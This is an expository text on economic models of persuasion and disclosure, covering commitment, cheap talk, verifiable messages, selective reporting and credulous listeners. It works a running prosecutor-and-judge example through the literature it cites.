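In the courtroom, imagine that a laboratory follows the prosecutor's announced procedure with probability χ, and that otherwise the prosecutor dictates the report. A prosecutor who dictates the report always makes it "guilty". If the announced procedure accuses a share x of innocent defendants, an innocent defendant faces an accusation with probability χx + (1 − χ), and the judge will convict as long as this is no more than 3/7. The prosecutor uses up the whole allowance by announcing

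x = 1 − 4/(7χ).

| Probability that the rule binds (χ) | Innocent defendants accused under the announced rule | Innocent defendants accused overall | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 43% | 0.60 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0% | 43% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 0 |

As χ falls, the prosecutor offsets the tampering by announcing a more honest procedure. At χ = 4/7, the announced procedure is fully honest, and all 30 false accusations come from tampering. Below 4/7, the prosecutor can't make the procedure any more honest. At χ = 0.5, tampering alone gets half of the innocent defendants accused, which is too many for the judge to convict. Adding more messages doesn't help, because a prosecutor who is free to choose will always send the one most likely to lead to a conviction, and that message will be sent about more innocent defendants than guilty ones.

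The payoff therefore drops at a single value of χ from 0.60 to 0, which is what the prosecutor gets from cheap talk. Lipnowski and colleagues call this a collapse of trust. They prove that, for a sender with fixed motives, it happens at some prior and some χ whenever commitment can benefit the sender at all. It almost never happens close to χ = 1, so a slight doubt about a strong institution does the sender little harm. The prosecutor can withstand much more doubt than that, since the judge keeps convicting as long as no more than three reports in seven are dictated.

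A weaker institution can leave the receiver better informed. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a country's leader commissions a report from the central bank to persuade a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if it thinks the chance is below 1/4, and 1 otherwise. If the report always follows the announced rule, the leader picks a rule that puts the firm's estimate at 3/4 half the time and at 1/4 the other half. Investment averages 1.5, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the rule binds only two times in three, the leader has to announce a fully honest report for good news to raise investment. Average investment falls to 1.33, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

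The judge never benefits in this way. Under the best rule, the word "innocent" already reveals everything, so the prosecutor has no bad news left to give up in exchange for trust. For receivers who can benefit, Habu concludes that it is best not to learn everything they could about the sender's reliability, because what they will find out affects how much information the sender is willing to provide.

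### Law, public procedure and published totals

Commitment is a demanding assumption. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, divide it into three parts: the sender chooses a rule in advance, honestly tells the receiver what it is, and then follows it. The third part is difficult for the prosecutor, because an accusation would win a conviction in each of the 40 cases where the rule calls for the message "innocent".

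Sometimes the law binds the speaker. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the United States Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold material evidence favourable to the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer incriminating evidence, so the law and self-interest together produce a full report. The prosecutor still decides which evidence to look for, and the 3/7 rule applies to that choice. Clinical researchers can also be bound in advance, because leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients.

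A receiver who can't watch the sender apply a rule may still be able to count the results. In Lin and Liu's (2022) *Credible Persuasion*, the receiver sees how often the sender uses each message but not how the messages match the states. Universities, for example, often publish the distribution of their grades. A sender who has promised 60 accusations in 100 cases cannot make 100 without the receiver noticing. It can only change which 60 people it accuses. The prosecutor gains nothing from doing so, because a conviction is worth 1 whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Lin and Liu prove that every rule is credible in this sense when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, so published totals are enough to preserve the prosecutor's payoff of 0.60.

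Their example of a used-car dealer shows how much that condition matters. Thirty per cent of the dealer's cars are good and 70 per cent are bad, and buyers will buy a car only if they are at least 50 per cent sure it is good. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, but an unsold good car is worth 1 to the dealer and an unsold bad one nothing. As in the courtroom, the best rule passes all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, for an average payoff of 1.2. But out of every 100 cars, the dealer can fail all 30 good ones and pass 60 bad ones without changing the number that pass. This would raise the average payoff to 1.5 if buyers still trusted the label. Buyers can foresee this, so no car is sold. If the sender gains more from placing good cases than bad ones, as a school does when it cares more about finding jobs for its able students, swapping is unprofitable and the best rule survives.

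Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, look for rules that a sender would be less tempted to break. They require that, once the sender knows the state, no message it has to send leaves it worse off than giving no information would have. In their example, a credit agency gets 1 when a lender makes a small loan and 10 when it makes a huge one. The lender makes a small loan if the chance of repayment is at least 0.3 and a huge one only if repayment is certain. If half of all borrowers are creditworthy, revealing everything earns the agency 5 on average. This rule fails the requirement because the agency gets 0 each time it names a bad borrower, when it would have got 1 by giving no information. Under rules that meet the requirement, the most the agency can earn on average is about 3.6.

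The courtroom rule already passes the test, because saying "innocent" leads to an acquittal, as saying nothing would. This is weak reassurance, because the test only compares each message with saying nothing, while the prosecutor is tempted to say "guilty" when the rule calls for "innocent".

### Reputation

A prosecutor who appears in court for years might keep to the rule for the sake of future cases. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient sender who faces a new receiver in each period. Every receiver can see what the sender said in the past and what turned out to be true. The payoffs are the same as in the courtroom, except that the sender also bears a psychological cost c, measured in convictions, for each false message. The sender knows c, but receivers know only its possible values. These are all less than 1, so even a sender with the highest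 possible c would lie to a receiver who believed whatever it said.

With the courtroom's prior, the most that a sender with cost c can earn in the long run is

0.3 × [1 + (C − c) / (0.6 + 0.4C)],

where C is the highest cost that receivers consider possible. If they know the sender's cost, C equals c and the formula gives 0.30. Reputation then recovers the payoff from telling the whole truth and nothing more. The obstacle is that the best rule is random. When a false accusation comes to light, later judges cannot tell whether it was one of the three in seven that the rule permits or a breach. To keep the prosecutor in line they have to respond with acquittals even when the prosecutor has done nothing wrong, and the lost convictions cancel the gain.

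The sender does better when receivers are uncertain about its scruples. A sender with no qualms about lying can earn 0.49 if receivers think its cost of lying might be as high as 0.5, and 0.58 if they think it might be 0.9. Its earnings approach the full 0.60 as that upper limit approaches 1. The sender tells the truth often enough to look scrupulous, uses some of that reputation to lie, then rebuilds it. No sender in Pei's model follows the 3/7 rule throughout, whatever its cost of lying. If receivers believe the cost might be well above 1, so that lying would never be worthwhile, some of the less scrupulous senders may earn less.

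Other models of reputation reach 0.60 in different ways. Pei describes work by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti in which receivers think the sender may be following the best rule mechanically, and a patient sender can profit by being mistaken for one who does. In Best and Quigley's model, the sender uses a private randomising device to decide when to lie. Later receivers see the device's outcomes, so they can tell permitted lies from breaches. Pei objects that the sender would rather not reveal those outcomes truthfully, so this solution also requires a commitment. *Dynamic Persuasion*, a 2026 paper on reputation, cites a more general result that long-run reputation usually cannot fully replace commitment.

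Repetition also gives the receiver a chance to bargain. The judge does no better under the 3/7 rule than by acquitting everybody, and so would lose nothing by refusing to convict anyone until the prosecutor adopted a more honest rule. The prosecutor would meanwhile lose 60 convictions in 100. Lin and colleagues argue that most of the sender's leverage in Bayesian persuasion comes from being the one to propose the rule, and that repeated meetings don't automatically give the sender that privilege.

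### Private tests and selective reporting

Commitment matters less if the sender can hide evidence but not forge it. In Arieli and Stewart's (2026) *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender runs tests in private and shows the receiver whichever genuine results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. A drug company might be in this position when it submits only some of its trials to a regulator.

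Arieli and Stewart's method is easy to adapt to the courtroom. Suppose the prosecutor can always run at least one test, and after each test has an even chance of being able to run another. Every test comes out positive if the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is innocent, it comes out positive with probability f. The prosecutor runs as many as possible, shows the judge one positive result if there is one, and otherwise shows a negative. An innocent defendant escapes only if every test is negative, which happens with probability

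½(1 − f) / [1 − ½(1 − f)].

The judge will convict on a positive result only if this is at least 4/7, so the prosecutor chooses f = 3/11. Taken at face value, one positive result would put the probability of guilt at 0.61. The judge allows for results the prosecutor may be hiding, arrives at 0.5 and convicts. The prosecutor gets a conviction with probability 0.60 without having promised anything or said anything false. The judge's suspicion leads the prosecutor to choose a more accurate test, which wrongly implicates 27 per cent of innocent defendants, compared with 43 per cent when the judge can be sure there was only one result.

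This doesn't work for every sender. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), study a related model in which the sender starts with a public test and may be able to run more in private. They call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by disclosing anything further. Both of the judge's posteriors are credible, because at 0.5 the prosecutor already has a conviction and at 0 no genuine evidence could produce one. The central bank's best report sometimes leaves the firm's belief at 1/4 when the economy is good, and that belief is not credible because the bank would then want to reveal more. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei prove that a sender who always wants the receiver's belief to be higher can achieve the commitment payoff, however many tests the sender may be able to run, if and only if every belief the best rule produces is credible.

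Arieli and Stewart find another weak point, which does affect the prosecutor. There may be some chance that no test is possible, in which case the prosecutor has no result to show and has to stay silent. The judge must acquit when the prosecutor is silent, because otherwise a prosecutor with only negative results would stay silent too. Some guilty defendants then go free, so the prosecutor can't get the full 0.60. With a one in ten chance that no test is possible, the same scheme yields 0.54.

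## When the speaker can be vague but not false

Cheap talk fails in the courtroom because the prosecutor can say "guilty" about anybody. Suppose the prosecutor still makes no promises but can't say anything false. The prosecutor can then say "guilty" or "guilty or innocent" about a guilty defendant, and "innocent" or "guilty or innocent" about an innocent one. Silence is equivalent to "guilty or innocent", since it rules nothing out.

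Several things might prevent a seller from making false claims but not vague ones. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, mentions product demonstrations, which let the buyer check a claim, and truth-in-advertising laws. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, adds warranties. A diamond seller can promise in writing to take a stone back if an independent expert finds that it weighs less than stated, and buyers will ignore the claims of a seller who refuses to do this. Warranties only work for claims that a third party could verify. A doctor can document a class rank at medical school, but not being the best ulcer doctor in the world.

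### Why silence becomes the worst news

In one of Grossman's examples, a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty.

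In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith works through the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 show employers their grades. Employers will assume that the others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to show theirs too. The students who remain silent then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 also show their grades. This continues until employers take silence to mean a 2.0. Economists call this process unravelling.

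Milgrom proves the result for a buyer who can buy any quantity. A seller can always reveal everything, and would do so rather than accept an estimate below what the facts support, so the buyer's estimates are never too low. A Bayesian buyer's estimates are also right on average, so none can be too high, and every estimate is correct. The buyer reaches these estimates by assuming that whatever the seller withholds is as bad as the seller's words allow.

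Milgrom rules out a babbling equilibrium here because a buyer who sees proof of high quality will want to act on it.

In the courtroom example, when the prosecutor says "guilty", the judge has to believe it and convicts. When the prosecutor says "guilty or innocent", the judge reasons that a prosecutor with a guilty defendant would have said "guilty", and acquits. The judge therefore decides every case correctly, and the prosecutor earns 0.30, the same as by telling the whole truth. Without commitment, V(true) is exactly 0.30, and a prosecutor who is able to lie loses all of it. Unravelling can fail when receivers draw no inference from silence, but that wouldn't help this prosecutor, because a judge who learns nothing acquits anyway.

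### A receiver with only two choices

Milgrom's buyer responds to slightly better news by buying slightly more, so every seller with better-than-average news gains by revealing it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies receivers who have only a few options and so can't adjust to small differences in the news. If a judge can only convict or acquit, a prosecutor with overwhelming evidence gains nothing by distinguishing it from evidence that is just good enough to convict.

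The effect appears in a version of the example that replaces guilt and innocence with a scale. The prosecutor knows the strength of the evidence, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the judge convicts if its expected strength is at least 0.7. If the prosecutor always reveals the exact strength, the judge convicts 30 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the prosecutor says "at least 0.4" whenever that is true and "below 0.4" otherwise. The first statement is true 60 per cent of the time, and the judge convicts on it because strengths between 0.4 and 1 average 0.7. A prosecutor with evidence of 0.3 can't say "at least 0.4", because it would be false. Saying "at least 0.3" doesn't help if the judge responds to any unexpected statement by assuming the weakest evidence consistent with it. A prosecutor with evidence of 0.9 could prove its exact strength, but gains nothing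 by doing so because "at least 0.4" already gets a conviction.

Commitment could not raise the share of convictions above 0.6. If the judge convicts in a share q of cases, the average strength of those cases is highest when they are the strongest ones, with strengths from 1 − q to 1. That average is 1 − q/2, which is at least 0.7 only if q is at most 0.6.

So the prosecutor gets the full commitment payoff without lying or promising anything. A prosecutor who could lie would say "at least 0.4" every time, so the average strength would be 0.5 and the judge would always acquit. Here V(true) is 0.60 and V(any) is 0.

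The vague statement is still deceptive in Sobel's sense, because the prosecutor could have given the exact figure. It is also damaging in half of the cases where the prosecutor uses it, because the judge would have acquitted if told the exact figure was between 0.4 and 0.7. If a conviction is worth the strength of the evidence minus 0.7 to the judge, and an acquittal is worth nothing, the judge gets an average of 0.045 per case under full disclosure and zero under the vague statement, the same as from acquitting everybody.

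Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If the judge takes "at least 0.4" to mean exactly 0.4, the prosecutor has to prove a strength of 0.7 or more to get a conviction. Any cutoff between 0.4 and 0.7 can also be an equilibrium, so the conviction rate can be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent. Shishkin and colleagues find that in a wide class of these games, too, full disclosure is best for the receiver, some vaguer equilibrium is best for the sender, and every sender payoff in between is possible. Which equilibrium occurs depends on how receivers have come to read vague statements.

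### When true statements can replace a promise

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, give the exact condition under which a sender can do without commitment. Their sender wants the same thing in every state, and their receiver has finitely many actions. A commitment outcome is a description of what the receiver does in each state when a committed sender uses a best rule. The sender can get the commitment payoff with true messages alone if and only if some commitment outcome

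- is deterministic, meaning that the receiver takes a single action in each state, and
- gives the sender, in every state, at least the payoff from revealing that state.

The sender can achieve an outcome that meets both requirements by using one message for each action, which lists the states in which the receiver should take that action. The sender can't use the wrong message because it would be false, and has no reason to reveal more.

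Both conditions are necessary. If the sender would do better in some state by revealing it, the sender would do so, and the outcome would not be an equilibrium. If the receiver's action varied within a single state, the sender would always choose the message that led to the action it preferred, unless the receiver chose at random after hearing that message. But a receiver chooses at random only when indifferent, and a committed sender would do better if the receiver settled such ties in the sender's favour, so the outcome could not have been the best a committed sender could achieve.

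In the two-state courtroom, the only commitment outcome convicts all the guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The guilty are already convicted and proof of innocence leads to an acquittal, so the prosecutor could not do better by revealing any state. But the outcome is not deterministic, because the judge convicts some innocent defendants and acquits others. A prosecutor free to choose would send the message that leads to conviction for all 70 innocent defendants. On the evidence scale, the judge always convicts at 0.5 and always acquits at 0.3, so the outcome meets both requirements.

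With only two states, nothing distinguishes one innocent defendant from another, so the prosecutor can pick out 30 of them only by chance. An irrelevant detail can replace chance if the sender can prove it, as in Kamenica and Lin's grading example. Suppose the prosecutor can prove a defendant's birthday, which has nothing to do with guilt, and birthdays are spread evenly over the year. About 3/7 of them fall by 5 June. The statement "this defendant is guilty or has a birthday by 5 June" is true of all 30 guilty defendants and about 30 innocent ones. The prosecutor could not say it about the other 40 without lying. If the judge convicts on hearing it, the prosecutor's payoff is almost exactly 0.60. Titova and Zhang prove that verifiable labels can restore any commitment outcome that gives the sender at least the payoff from revealing the state.

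More detailed states make this kind of sorting possible without any special label. If the states form a continuum in which no single state has positive probability, a deterministic commitment outcome always exists. If the receiver also has only two actions, at least one such outcome meets both requirements, so commitment adds nothing. With finitely many states and two actions, the sender's loss from lacking commitment is smaller than the probability of a single state. For example, a prosecutor who could prove only the month of birth could win convictions of the innocent defendants born from January to May, about 29 people, and would lose less than one conviction in 100 cases.

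When the listener has three possible actions, a sender may prefer to reveal the state. Shishkin and colleagues describe a seller whose product is equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the product with an add-on if expected quality is at least 0.75, the product alone if it is at least 0.5, and otherwise nothing. The seller earns 1 from the bundle. If the product alone earns 0.5, then under the best rule the seller could commit to, it sells the bundle with the message "the quality is either between 0.25 and 0.31 or above 0.69". This rule works equally well without commitment. If the product alone earns 0.6, the best rule with commitment has the seller sell only the product at qualities as high as 0.83. Without commitment this rule fails, because a seller with a quality of 0.8 could sell the bundle by revealing it. The loss is small, as the seller averages 0.609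 in the best equilibrium without commitment and would average 0.6125 with it.

Being able to prove things can also hurt a sender. Suppose the credit agency from the previous section still gets 1 for a small loan, but a huge loan is worth only 1.5 to it instead of 10. Half of the borrowers are still creditworthy. If the agency could prove nothing, the lender would make everyone a small loan, and the agency would average 1. If it can prove that a borrower is creditworthy, it will always do so to get the 1.5. The lender then infers from the agency's silence that the other borrowers are bad, and the agency averages only 0.75. V(any) is therefore 0.25 higher than V(true), even though no individual lie would gain the agency anything.

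### Senders who may have nothing to show

Milgrom notes that in his basic model the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information.

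Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, sets out the standard model. With probability p, the manager doesn't know the firm's value and has to stay silent. Otherwise the manager knows it, and can either disclose it truthfully or say nothing. If investors pay y for a silent firm, an informed manager discloses any value above y and hides any value below it. The price y must equal the average value of all silent firms, whether the manager is uninformed or hiding something. This gives

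p(μ − y) = (1 − p) ∫ F(x) dx,

where μ is the average value of all firms, F(x) is the probability that a firm's value is below x, and the integral runs from the lowest possible value up to y. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solution is y = √p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that the manager is uninformed | Price of a silent firm | Informed managers who stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
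| 1% | 0.09 | 9% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 41% |

In the third row, 25 managers in 100 know nothing, and their firms are worth 0.5 on average. Another 25 know that their firms are worth less than 1/3, and these firms average 1/6. Both groups stay silent, and investors pay the average value of the 50 firms, which is 1/3. Even a 1 per cent chance that the manager is uninformed lets the 9 per cent of informed managers with the least valuable firms hide. Staying silent benefits them as much as falsely claiming to know nothing would.

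In the more general model of Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, full revelation is never an equilibrium when the receiver is unsure whether the sender is informed. What the sender hides depends on its interests. For example, a manager who always wants a higher share price hides the worst news, while a manager whose interests broadly match the investors' discloses extremely bad news and hides moderately bad news.

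This kind of doubt doesn't help the prosecutor when 30 defendants in 100 are guilty, since the judge acquits when the prosecutor is silent. If the prosecutor lacked proof in one guilty case in ten, convictions would fall from 30 to 27. But suppose 70 defendants in 100 were guilty and the prosecutor had no evidence half the time. If the prosecutor disclosed all proof of guilt and hid all proof of innocence, he would stay silent about 35 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. The judge would convict everyone, because most defendants would be guilty even when the prosecutor was silent.

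Jiang uses the model to predict that managers will release more bad news as an earnings announcement approaches, because investors become surer that the manager is informed. But Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma finding that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers forecast bad news. Smith suggests that managers may also care about lawsuits or a reputation for candour. Firms may also stay silent because disclosure can be costly, for example by helping competitors. If disclosure costs c and values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, firms worth less than 2c stay silent. Smith thinks that costs better explain silence when managers clearly have the information, as when they redact contracts, and that Dye's model suits drug trials, whose results arrive at unpredictable times.

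### Choosing among true facts

A sender may also know more than the receiver can take in. Milgrom considers a salesman with many facts about a product and a buyer who can absorb only k of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies a sender who shares one true anecdote and wants the receiver's action to be somewhat higher or lower than the receiver would like. When the sender has many anecdotes, even a small disagreement leads it to pick one close to the most extreme. A Bayesian receiver corrects for this and is right on average. But extreme anecdotes are a less precise guide to the truth than typical ones, so both sides lose, as in cheap talk with a constant bias, even though every message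 here is true. In some cases, the receiver does better listening to a like-minded person with a few anecdotes than to an expert with thousands. If the sender could commit in advance to a rule for choosing anecdotes, it would generally share the most representative one.

### When proof covers only part of a claim

Sometimes a sender can prove one thing and must rely on cheap talk for the rest. In Wu (2022), *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, half of all job applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. Every applicant values a finance job at 2 and an accounting job at 1. The firm gains 1 from placing a skilled worker in the right job and loses 2 on any other hire. Analysts and accountants have the same degree, which proves that they are skilled but not which of the two they are.

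If nobody could prove anything, the firm would reject everyone. When skilled workers can prove they have a degree, applicants get an average payoff of 0.5 in the best equilibrium. Analysts show the degree and ask for the finance job, and so do half of the accountants. The firm offers the finance job to only half of those who ask, so asking for it is worth no more on average than the accounting job, and accountants have no reason to ask for it more often. If skilled workers could also prove their field, full disclosure would raise the average payoff to 0.75.

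Partial proof can also replace commitment when the sender chooses what to investigate. In Escudé (2026), *Covert learning and disclosure*, the sender investigates in secret and can then make only certain checkable claims. In the courtroom, suppose an auditor will certify only that the evidence puts the probability of guilt at t or more. The judge should assume that a certified case only just reaches t, because if the judge expected stronger evidence, the prosecutor could secretly use a less demanding test and earn the certificate more often. The prosecutor therefore does best with a test that earns the certificate in a share 0.3/t of cases.

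| Level the auditor certifies (t) | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

At t = 0.4, the certificate is useless because the judge needs at least 0.5. At t = 0.5, it fully replaces the prosecutor's promise.

In Escudé's own example, the prior is 1/4, and the sender gets 1 if the receiver's belief reaches 0.4 and 3 if it reaches 0.8. The sender earns 0.50 on average when it can prove only that the probability is at least 0.5, and 0.83 when it can also prove that it is at least 0.9. With commitment, it would earn 0.94. Escudé shows that a sender can match the commitment payoff whenever, for every strength of evidence, it has a claim it could not make with weaker evidence. Receivers do best when the sender can prove only certainties. A prosecutor in that position would investigate every case until the answer was certain, and the judge would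 decide all 100 correctly.

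## How much the listener sees through

A prosecutor who lies freely wins every conviction from a credulous judge but none from a Bayesian one. Most audiences contain both kinds of listener, so whether lying helps the speaker depends on how many there are of each and on what the credulous ones fail to notice.

### A mixed bench

Suppose a share q of judges are credulous, the rest are Bayesian, and the prosecutor can't tell which kind will hear a case. The prosecutor can say "guilty", "innocent" or "guilty or innocent", and has only one phrase for each meaning, as Sobel assumes. A credulous judge convicts on "guilty" and acquits on "innocent". The judge also acquits on "guilty or innocent", because it leaves the probability of guilt at 0.3.

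A prosecutor who can't lie and makes no promises can win a conviction from either kind of judge by saying "guilty" about a guilty defendant. No true statement will convict an innocent defendant, since the Bayesian judge treats a vague statement as an admission that the defendant is innocent. The payoff is therefore 0.30 whatever q is.

If this prosecutor can commit to a rule, there are two sensible choices. Telling the whole truth earns 0.30. Following the 3/7 rule in its truthful wording, "guilty or innocent", wins 60 convictions from Bayesian judges and none from credulous ones, or 0.6(1 − q) on average. Mixing the two rules earns something in between, so the prosecutor picks whichever earns more.

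A prosecutor who can lie but can't commit earns exactly q. Calling everybody guilty earns at least q, since credulous judges then always convict. The prosecutor also can't earn more than q. As in ordinary cheap talk, every message the prosecutor uses must bring the same chance of conviction, and at least one of them leaves the Bayesian judges' belief in guilt at 0.3 or lower. They acquit on that message, so at most the credulous judges convict.

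A prosecutor who can do both can earn 0.60 with the 3/7 rule, but must now use the word "guilty" so that both kinds of judge convict. The prosecutor can instead give up on the Bayesian judges and call everybody guilty, which earns q. Targeting each group of judges separately does no better than the 3/7 rule. Saying "guilty or innocent" about a half-guilty group of 60, for the Bayesian judges, and "guilty" about the other 40, for the credulous ones, earns only 0.6 − 0.2q.

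| Prosecutor's payoff | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, true messages only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No commitment, lies possible | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gain from being able to lie | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Commitment, true messages only | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Commitment, lies possible | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
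| Gain from being able to lie | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Without commitment, the prosecutor benefits from being able to lie only if more than 30 per cent of judges are credulous, a threshold equal to the prior probability that a defendant is guilty. More generally, if a share p of defendants were guilty, with p below one half, and a share q of judges were credulous, enforced honesty would convict a share p of defendants and lying would convict a share q. A prosecutor with weaker cases therefore needs fewer credulous judges to benefit from lying. If only one defendant in twenty is guilty, more than one judge in twenty must be credulous.

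With commitment, the gain is 0.6q until q, the share of credulous judges, reaches 0.5. Over that range the prosecutor wants the same 60 people convicted with or without lies, and falsely saying "guilty" serves only to persuade the credulous judges. The gain then stays at 0.30 until q reaches 0.6. Above 0.6 the gain is q − 0.30, and commitment no longer helps because the prosecutor stops trying to persuade the Bayesian judges.

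When the share of credulous judges is below 0.6, the Bayesian judges protect the credulous ones, because a committed prosecutor has to keep the word "guilty" believable. If half of the judges are credulous, for example, the credulous judges convict 30 innocent people in every 100 cases. Without commitment, the prosecutor has no reason to hold back, and the credulous judges convict all 70 innocent people.

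These figures depend on what the prosecutor can say. With two phrases for guilt, a committed prosecutor could say "guilty" about the 60 defendants of whom half are guilty and "culpable" about the other 40. Bayesian judges would know how the prosecutor used each word and acquit on "culpable", while credulous judges would convict on both, for a payoff of 0.6 + 0.4q. The prosecutor would get the same payoff by knowing in advance which judges were credulous. Allowing more kinds of true statements has the opposite effect. If the prosecutor could truthfully say "half of the people I describe this way are guilty", a credulous judge would accept the odds and convict. Honest commitment would then give a payoff of 0.60 at every q, and lying would add nothing until q passed 0.6.

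### Believing claims and ignoring silence

Sobel's credulous receiver makes two mistakes. It believes whatever the sender says, which rewards lying, and it draws no conclusion from what the sender leaves out, which rewards omission. A listener can make one mistake without the other. For example, a shopper might trust only certified claims on a label but never wonder why the label doesn't mention salt.

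Suppose a judge accepts only proof but infers nothing from silence. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor gains nothing from this naivety, because silence leaves the probability of guilt at 0.3 and the judge acquits. If 70 were guilty, silence would leave the probability at 0.7 and the judge would convict. The prosecutor could then win all 100 convictions without a false statement by saying nothing about the 30 innocent defendants. A Bayesian judge might treat that silence as a sign of innocence and acquit all 30.

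The speaker can therefore succeed just by leaving things out when the listener already leans the speaker's way. When the listener leans the other way, the speaker has to say something that changes the listener's mind, and whether it must be false depends on what true things the speaker could say.

Suppose the prosecutor can't prove guilt outright but has several genuine pieces of evidence. Each piece independently points to guilt with probability 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if not, so one incriminating piece doubles the odds of guilt. The judge starts at odds of 3 to 7. One incriminating piece brings them to 6 to 7, which is not enough to convict, and two bring them to 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63. If there are two incriminating pieces, the prosecutor shows those and leaves out the rest, and the judge doesn't ask about what was left out.

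| Pieces of evidence | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 16% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 99% | 66% | 0.76 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.97 |

If the judge also believed false claims, lying would earn 1 in every row, so it would add the full 1 when there is one piece of evidence but only 0.03 when there are ten. A Bayesian judge who knew there were ten pieces would learn almost nothing from seeing two of them, since nearly every innocent defendant has two.

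A strictly literal judge can also be misled by true statements. If the prosecutor can mention birthdays, the sentence "this defendant is guilty or was born on 9 March" is true of any innocent person born on that day. A judge who only rules out what the sentence excludes ends up 99 per cent sure of guilt. A prosecutor who used sentences like this about the innocent and said "guilty" about the guilty would never lie, and would earn 0.3 + 0.7q without any commitment. That beats the liar's q at every q below 1, because Bayesian judges would still believe the word "guilty". Real listeners would presumably ask why the birthday was relevant. But the example shows that the 30 per cent threshold applies when the prosecutor can talk only about guilt or innocence, so that no true statement can make an innocent defendant look guilty.

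### Inflated numbers for a mixed market

The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. A sender who wants only a limited exaggeration treats a mixed audience differently, as Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show. Their main application is a stock analyst who addresses a whole market and cares about its average response. The analyst knows that the true value is x and wants the average to be x + b. A share q of investors take the announced number at face value, and the rest know the analyst's habits. In equilibrium the analyst announces

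m(x) = x + b/q.

The Bayesian investors subtract b/q from the analyst's message, m(x) = x + b/q, and arrive at x. The credulous investors, a fraction q of the total, believe the message. The average belief is (1 − q)x + q(x + b/q) = x + b, which is what the analyst wanted.

Suppose a share is worth $30, the analyst wants the market to value it at $31, and a quarter of investors are credulous. The analyst announces $34. The credulous investors believe it, the rest work out that the share is worth $30, and the average valuation is $31. That is the analyst's target, so the analyst has no reason to announce anything else. If only one investor in ten were credulous, the analyst would announce $40 and the average would still be $31.

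The analyst's success thus doesn't depend on how many investors are credulous, provided some are. But the investors' losses grow as the credulous share shrinks, so educating some investors makes things worse for those who remain credulous. If an investor's loss is the square of the error, each credulous investor loses (b/q)², and their combined loss, averaged over the whole market, is b²/q. In the example, this average rises from 4 to 10 as the credulous share falls from a quarter to a tenth.

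The Bayesian investors, however, benefit from the presence of credulous ones. They learn the exact value, whereas in a market without credulous investors, a biased analyst could credibly convey only a few broad ranges. Kartik and colleagues explain that credulous listeners turn cheap talk into "costly talk". The analyst limits the exaggeration because too much would push the credulous investors' response further than the analyst wants. The courtroom has no such limit, because the prosecutor always wants more convictions.

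The scale must have no upper limit, since otherwise high values can't be told apart, as happened with the referees' top grades. The analyst must also care about the market's average response. When a single receiver is credulous with some probability, the sender still reveals the state to a Bayesian receiver but can't get exactly the response it wants, because a credulous receiver responds too strongly and a Bayesian one too weakly.

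Kartik and colleagues use the model to defend rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business. If all investors were Bayesian, a bank's conflict of interest would only make its research less believable, so the bank would want to remove the conflict voluntarily. When some investors are credulous, the bank doesn't have that motive. Compulsory separation would protect the credulous investors and make no difference to the others, who decode the research anyway.

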